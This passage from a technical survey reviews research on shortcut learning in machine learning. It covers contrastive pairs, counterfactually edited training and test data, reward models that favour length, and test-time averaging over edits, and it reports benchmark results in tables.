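Specialised methods can look better than they are if their designers tune them more carefully than the pooled network. DomainBed (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) checks for this with a shared set of tests and implementations. On its version of the rotated digits test, pooled training averaged 98.0% accuracy, and eight specialised methods scored between 97.9% and 98.1%. On PACS, the test with unfamiliar visual styles, pooled training reached 85.7%, invariant risk minimisation 84.4%, and CORAL, which aligns the statistics of representations across environments, 86.0%.

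Mahajan and colleagues ran their own methods on the same tests. On the digits, training on learned pairs scored 97.6% and training on random pairs 97.1%, both slightly worse than pooled training. This version of the digit test uses all 70,000 digits and mostly tests angles between the training angles, which leaves little for comparison to improve. On PACS, training on learned pairs scored 86.1% and training on random pairs 85.5%. Adding pairs made from an image and its augmented copy to the learned pairs raised the score to 87.5%.

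They also planted a shortcut in chest X-rays by shifting the healthy scans downwards in the training data from two sources. The test scans came from a third source and had no such shift:

| Source of the test scans | Pooled training | Random pairs | Learned pairs | Learned pairs and augmented copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | 55.1% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 64.3% |
| CheXpert | 60.9% | 55.3% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
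| NIH | 53.4% | 53.1% | 53.2% | 57.6% |

Learned pairs alone did better than pooled training on only one source, where results varied by several points between runs. The pairs with augmented copies helped on two sources. One of the augmentations, random cropping, moves the lungs within the image, so these pairs happened to vary the planted cue. On real scans, guessed pairs were much less useful than pairs that were certain to show the same patient.

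### Pairs chosen from a network's mistakes

A network that has learned a shortcut can also help choose the pairs. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) first train a network normally and use its predictions as a stand-in for the shortcut feature. If it classifies a duck on a lawn as a landbird, the lawn is probably the reason. They then train a second network with both a classification loss and a contrastive loss. For a duck on a lake, the positives are ducks that the first network misclassified as landbirds, and the negatives are landbirds that it misclassified as waterbirds. As in the earlier duck example, these pairs encourage the network to use the bird rather than the background.

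The researchers connect this to worst-group accuracy with a theorem. For each class, the loss on the worst group exceeds the average loss by at most a constant times the largest average distance between the representations of two of its groups, plus a term that shrinks as the groups grow. If ducks on lawns and ducks on lakes have nearly the same representation, the last layer must give them similar outputs. The theorem limits only the gap, which a network could keep small by doing equally badly on both groups, so the classification loss has to prevent that.

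On CelebA, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice, which only gives more weight to examples a first network got wrong. Across all the datasets tested, it beat the next-best method without group labels by an average of 3.6 points. But the two methods also differ in ways other than comparison. Zhang and colleagues often infer the groups by clustering the first network's representations, which worked better than using its predictions directly. Their way of choosing pairs also makes counterexamples appear more often in training, so part of the gain may come from reweighting. In their tests, other ways of choosing the pairs gave worse results.

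In a more closely matched test, where both methods were given the true group labels, the contrastive method beat group DRO, which reweights the groups, by 0.9 points on average. In the ablation by Park's group, comparing group averages likewise gave only a small gain. When the shortcut feature is known for every training image, comparison seems to add little to reweighting.

The table lists the main comparisons. The gains are in percentage points, and a negative number means that comparison did worse:

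| Study and task | Held fixed | Gain on the changed test or worst group | Extra information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, glasses | Images, labels, network, training procedure | 37 | Which photographs show the same person |
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, men and women | The same | 14 | The same |
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, stick figures | The same | 32 | 50 pairs showing the same figure |
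| Teney and colleagues, edited reviews | Original and edited texts, labels, model | 2.5 | Which edit belongs to which original |
| Teney and colleagues, VQA-CP | Original and edited examples, labels, model | 0.8 with the strong base model, −0.3 with the weak one | Which edit belongs to which original |
| Mahajan and colleagues, rotated digits, true pairs | Images, labels, network | 3 with five angles, 21 with two | Which images show the same digit |
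| Mahajan and colleagues, rotated digits, learned pairs | Images, labels, network | 2 with five angles, 10 with two, −0.4 on DomainBed | Which environment each image comes from |
| Zhang and colleagues, compared with the next-best method | Images, class labels | 3.6 on average | Groups inferred from a first network |
| Zhang and colleagues, compared with group DRO | Images, class labels, group labels | 0.9 on average | None beyond the group labels that both methods use |

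## Are minimally edited pairs worth more than new examples?

In the film-review experiment by Teney's group, most of the gain came from the edited reviews, and little from gradient supervision, which related each edit to its original. But people had to write those edits and could have spent the time writing or labelling new examples, so whether editing is worthwhile depends on how an edited example compares with a new one.

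### How people edit a label

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to reverse the verdicts of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. A revision took about five minutes. The training set contained 1,707 original reviews and one revision of each.

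The words that the workers left alone matter as much as the ones they changed. Suppose that "horror" appears in 60 negative reviews and 40 positive ones. If the workers reverse every verdict but keep the word, the revisions add 60 positive reviews and 40 negative ones that contain it. The word now appears in 100 reviews with each label, so it no longer predicts the label. Linear classifiers trained only on the originals had treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Adding the revisions broke both associations, without anyone having to identify genre as a shortcut feature beforehand.

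Kaushik and colleagues did compare the edits with an equal amount of ordinary data. They trained each model once on 3,400 original reviews and once on 1,700 originals with their revisions. The table shows accuracy for BERT and for an LSTM, a smaller network that started from random parameters:

| Test data | LSTM, originals only | LSTM, half edited | BERT, originals only | BERT, half edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
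| Original film reviews | 80.4% | 81.5% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 59.6% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 65.9% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Tweets | 55.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Models trained on edited reviews have an advantage on the edited test reviews, because the same procedure produced both sets. The last three rows are better evidence, since nobody edited those texts. Across five models and these three test sets, training on the edited data gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons. The gains were smaller for BERT, which was already pretrained on a large amount of text.

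Original reviews take little work to label, however, because they come with star ratings. The researchers also trained models on 19,000 originals, but they reported those models' accuracy only on film reviews. BERT trained this way scored 88.3% on the edited film reviews, below the 95.1% it scored when trained on far fewer reviews, half of them edited. The edits also had less effect when they made up a small part of the training data. A linear classifier scored 87.3% on edited reviews when half its training data was edited, but 76.2% when it trained on the same edits and 19,000 originals.

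Kaushik's group also edited pairs of sentences from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. One premise was "Students are inside of a lecture hall", and a worker changed the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which turned an implication into a contradiction. For each original pair, workers edited the premise twice and the hypothesis twice, once to fit each of the other two labels. Training BERT on this data instead of the same number of unedited pairs raised its accuracy on edited premises from 44.6% to 64.6% but lowered it on ordinary SNLI pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. The researchers did not test the inference models on text from other sources.

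### Editing the test instead

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of editing to build tests. A contrast set consists of slightly edited versions of one test example, most of which have a different label from the original. Researchers who knew the task well wrote the edits for ten datasets, without checking which edits fooled a model. For many of the datasets, 1,000 examples took about a week of one person's work.

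Besides accuracy, Gardner and colleagues measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edit right. A rule that ignores the edited words can still be right half the time, but its consistency is zero.

One of the ten tasks was to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words go with "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three go with "demanded". A leading parser correctly attached 64.7% of the original phrases and 46.0% of the edited ones, but it got both right in only 17.3% of pairs. If its errors on the two versions had been independent, that figure would have been about 30%. The parser apparently usually made the same attachment for a given combination of words, even when the rest of the phrase changed.

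Other models lost between 5 and 26 points on the edited examples. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using edits written by colleagues, and scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples, so the edits were not simply much harder. Passing a contrast set proves little, because a few edits cannot cover every way an example might change.

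These results show that editing examples exposes shortcuts, but not that training on the edited examples removes them. Gardner's group kept similar edits out of the training data because a model could learn new simple rules from them.

### Edited inference data against new data

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the comparison that was missing for inference. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, on three sets of sentence pairs. The first contained the 1,700 originals that Kaushik's workers had edited, the second added all the edits, and the third, a control, contained as many unedited SNLI pairs as there were pairs in the second. To reduce the influence of chance, they drew the control set five times and made 20 training runs with randomly chosen settings in each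 round of training.

SNLI's premises describe scenes, so the researchers tested the models on MNLI, whose premises come from ten other kinds of text. The models trained on edits did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than those trained on the same number of new, unedited pairs.

Huang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the variety of the wording. They counted the distinct words and the distinct sequences of four words in each training set:

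| Training set | Sentence pairs | Distinct words | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1,700 | 3,500 | 21,500 |
| Originals and edits | 8,300 | 4,800 | 42,500 |
| Unedited pairs | 8,300 | 6,200 | 60,200 |

The edits made the dataset almost five times as large but only doubled the number of distinct four-word sequences, because an edited sentence repeats most of the original. The edited set had about 70% as many distinct sequences as the unedited set of the same size. The researchers suggest that this more varied wording may explain the improvement over the originals. The counts are consistent with that but don't prove it, because the sets also differ in other ways. A direct test would vary the wording while keeping the number of examples and the proportion of edits fixed.

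Other tests were designed to expose particular weaknesses in the models. On most of these, models trained on the edited data again did about as well as models trained on the same amount of unedited data. The exception was a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase leaves the meaning unchanged, but models tend to treat a negation as a sign of contradiction. Models trained on the edited data did worse on this test than those trained on only the 1,700 originals. The edited set included all the originals, so the edits made the models less robust. Editing also did not fix the word-overlap shortcut. Accuracy on adversarial examples from McCoy and colleagues was consistently below 3%.

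The result matters in practice because Huang and colleagues assume that editing a sentence takes about as long as writing a new one. Khashabi and colleagues, whom they cite, had similarly concluded that editing questions about a passage is worthwhile only if it costs less than writing new ones.

Huang's experiment covers one task, one model and one collection of edits. It also treats the edits as ordinary training examples, so it doesn't test a loss that uses the pairing.

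### Features that the edits leave alone

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why edits can reduce reliance on shortcuts but still give disappointing results. In their example, the premise is that a woman is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor could make the hypothesis false by replacing "eating" with "drinking", or equally well by replacing "two" with "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, as "horror" did in the film reviews. Training then discourages the model from using the number, although it is a core feature.

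In their toy model, each feature equals the label, +1 or −1, times a fixed strength, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An edit moves a core feature to its typical value for the opposite label and leaves the other features unchanged. Least squares then finds the linear rule that best predicts the labels.

Suppose that one core feature has strength 0.5, another has strength 0.87 and the shortcut feature has strength 1. If the editors change only the 0.5 feature, the results are:

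| Training data | Weights (core 0.5, core 0.87, shortcut) | Accuracy, i.i.d. test | Shortcut independent of label | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.17, 0.29, 0.33 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edits to the 0.5 feature only | 0.40, 0, 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Edits to both core features | 0.25, 0.43, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Complete and partial edits both remove the shortcut, but complete edits keep both core features, while partial edits also remove the stronger one. A model trained on partial edits does worse than one trained without edits if the shortcut is uninformative in the test data, but better if the shortcut is reversed there.

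Joshi and He also state a proposition about how much of the core features editors must cover when the shortcut is independent of the label at test time. Let a be the edited features' share of the core features' total squared strength, which is 0.25 in the example. According to the proposition, partial edits are worse than none if a is below 0.767, but the paper's stated assumptions give a threshold of 0.5. The average squared difference from the ideal rule's output is (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) with partial edits and 1/6 without them, and these are equal at a = 0.5. Partial edits can still be worse than none, but editors need to cover less than the paper suggests.

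To look for the effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik's inference edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then compared it with a model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. Each column below is a test made of one type of edit:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
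| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on insertions by about 4 points and lowered it on changes to negation by 14. Training on replaced phrases carried over better to other types of edit. Accuracy was about 2 points higher than with unedited pairs on replaced and inserted words, but about 3 points lower on changed quantities and negation. Joshi and He think training on replaced phrases carried over better because replacing a phrase is a broad category that includes replacing a word.

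The pattern was weaker for questions about a passage. In that test, 683 examples of one edit type replaced some of the 9,427 ordinary questions in the training set. Training on examples with replaced words raised accuracy on every type of edit tested. For changes to quantities, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. The large share of unedited questions may have kept the other core features useful.

The benefit of editing also depended on the amount of data and the model. With fewer than about 2,000 examples, edited inference data gave better results on MNLI than the same amount of unedited data, but it gave worse results as the sets grew. BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. A model that has already learned many of the core features has less to gain from edits that highlight a few of them.

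### Correlations that editing adds

Editors can also create a shortcut. Inserting "not" is often the quickest way to contradict a sentence, so editors in a hurry will link negation to contradiction in the data. Joshi and He confirmed this in Kaushik's data: among pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, the share labelled as contradictions was higher with the edits than in the originals. The share labelled as implications was also higher among pairs whose two sentences had most of their words in common, which strengthens the shortcut that HANS tests.

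They then tested models on examples where a negation does not mean contradiction. On the test that Huang's group had used, models trained on edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on the same number of unedited pairs. On ordinary MNLI pairs of this kind, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%. These results support Huang's guess about why robustness fell.

Rewritten captions had the same weakness when researchers used them as hard negatives for image models. Kaushik's group tested for a different problem, that a model might recognise edited text and treat it differently. BERT could distinguish revised film reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. The differences it detected were harmless by themselves, because the originals and the revisions were each half positive and half negative. They would become a shortcut if people edited mostly in one direction, for instance by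 turning positive reviews negative.

### More varied edits

Defenders of editing can reply that these failures come from narrow edits rather than from editing itself. Joshi and He found some support for this. When they kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose. With all the types included, the edited data did better than the same number of unedited pairs, although edits usually helped in this size range.

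One response is to make larger edits, which *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) proposes as a way to make the added data richer. Larger edits bring in more new wording, which Huang's group found was missing, but they also make it less clear which change was responsible for the new label. Because an edit that rewrites everything is a new example, a study would have to compare larger edits with the same number of new examples, as well as with minimal edits, to show that they are worth making.

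Joshi and He suggest using language models to fill in different parts of a sentence and asking people to label the results. In 2020, Gardner's group advised against automatic edits that change the label, because writing them usually requires a model that can already do the task. That objection is weaker for tasks that language models now do well. Cheap edits also undermine Huang's assumption about cost. But a language model can also write new examples cheaply, so the right control would be an equal number of new examples from the same model.

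### Edited answers for reward models

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a network that scores answers, and adjust the chatbot to score well. People compare two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. In the standard method, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A₁ to answer A₂ is

1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))),

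where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. The loss therefore depends on the relation between two examples, yet reward models still learn shortcuts, such as preferring longer answers. If people's preferred answers tend to be longer, comparing answers gives the model no reason to ignore length.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method called Crome that adds two kinds of pair, without anyone having to name the shortcut:

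- Quality pairs. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- Neutral pairs. The method attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither is now relevant, so the reward model learns to score them equally.

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a part for relevant quality and a part for length. When two answers are paired with an unrelated question, the quality part is about the same for both, so the length part must shrink for their scores to be equal. These neutral pairs include the rewritten answers, which helps if making an answer clearer also made it longer. But a flexible network could learn to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant, and still score longer answers higher elsewhere.

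Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on safety questions by up to 13.2%. These gains are over standard baselines, so they do not show how much an equal number of additional ordinary preference pairs would have helped. Crome also keeps only the generated pairs on which an existing reward model was wrong or uncertain, so a fair control would select the ordinary pairs in the same way.

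### Fine-tuning on "what if" questions

Examples of counterfactual reasoning can themselves contain a shortcut. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) studied questions such as "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, a model must accept one false premise and combine it with facts it already knows. These questions are not training examples edited to change their labels.

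The researchers trained small transformers on an invented network of facts until the models could combine two facts correctly. They then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of three kinds of question, in which a false premise changed the first fact needed for the answer, changed the second, or was irrelevant. In the Paris question, the answer appears in the premise, and the models soon learned to repeat whatever the premise introduced. That rule fails if the premise moves New York to Canada and the question is still about the Eiffel Tower. The models never did well on irrelevant premises, even though these made up a third of the fine-tuning data.

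As a control, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the models to write out the intermediate steps for ordinary factual questions. The models reached 100%, so fine-tuning did not always ruin what they knew. The control shows that the new task was the problem, but not that ordinary data would have been more useful, and the researchers do not say that the amount of data was the same. When they instead mixed the counterfactual questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on all three kinds of question, so the same sort of data worked or failed depending on when the model saw it.

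They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual examples with explanations. Its accuracy rose to about 90% when the premise added new information, but stayed close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, when the premise contradicted something it had already learned. They did not compare these examples with 160 ordinary ones.

### Averaging over edits at test time

Examples can also be edited after training. In the two-feature model, averaging the outputs for a pair that differed only in the shortcut feature cancelled the shortcut's contribution. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. For each test example, an editor writes one version for every value of a known shortcut feature and leaves the evidence for the label unchanged. The method then averages the model's predictions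 for these versions.

One of their tasks is to decide from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal, where the shortcut feature is gender. In training, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. If occupation-related content and gender are independent once the occupation is known, an ideal classifier's log-odds for "paralegal" are

log-odds from the content + ln [P(gender | paralegal) / P(gender | attorney)].

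The second term is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for a woman and −2.94 for a man. If the content alone makes "paralegal" 60% likely, the model gives 97% when the biography describes a woman and 7% when it describes a man. The average is 52% whichever version the model received. This is closer to 50% than the 60% based on content alone, but Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with fixed weights ranks all the biographies in the correct order. They also propose weighting each version by the probability the model assigns to its text, which can correct the percentages, and a set of checks for choosing between the two methods.

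In the other task, the model judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the shortcut feature was a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct". The researchers fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on data with a 95% shortcut and reversed the correlation in the test. With fine-tuning on the labels only, the average AUCs were:

| Method | Mathematics | Occupation |
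|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Same model, averaged over edits | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Model fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

The model trained on balanced data is a demanding control, because it was trained with the same procedure on examples in which the shortcut feature was independent of the label. Averaging matched it on occupation and did worse on mathematics. When the models had also learned to predict the input text, the full method scored 0.725 on mathematics and the balanced model scored 0.688. So the edits sometimes replaced balanced training data without retraining, but did not consistently improve on it. Matton's group did not compare averaging with training a model on both versions of every example.

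The averaging also helped models that had no fine-tuning. AUC rose from 0.113 to 0.609 on mathematics, but only from 0.762 to 0.792 on occupation. The method needs someone to name the shortcut and an editor that can change it cleanly. It also loses any performance the shortcut adds when the correlation still holds. On mathematics tests that matched the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model alone scored 0.964, compared with 0.676 after averaging.
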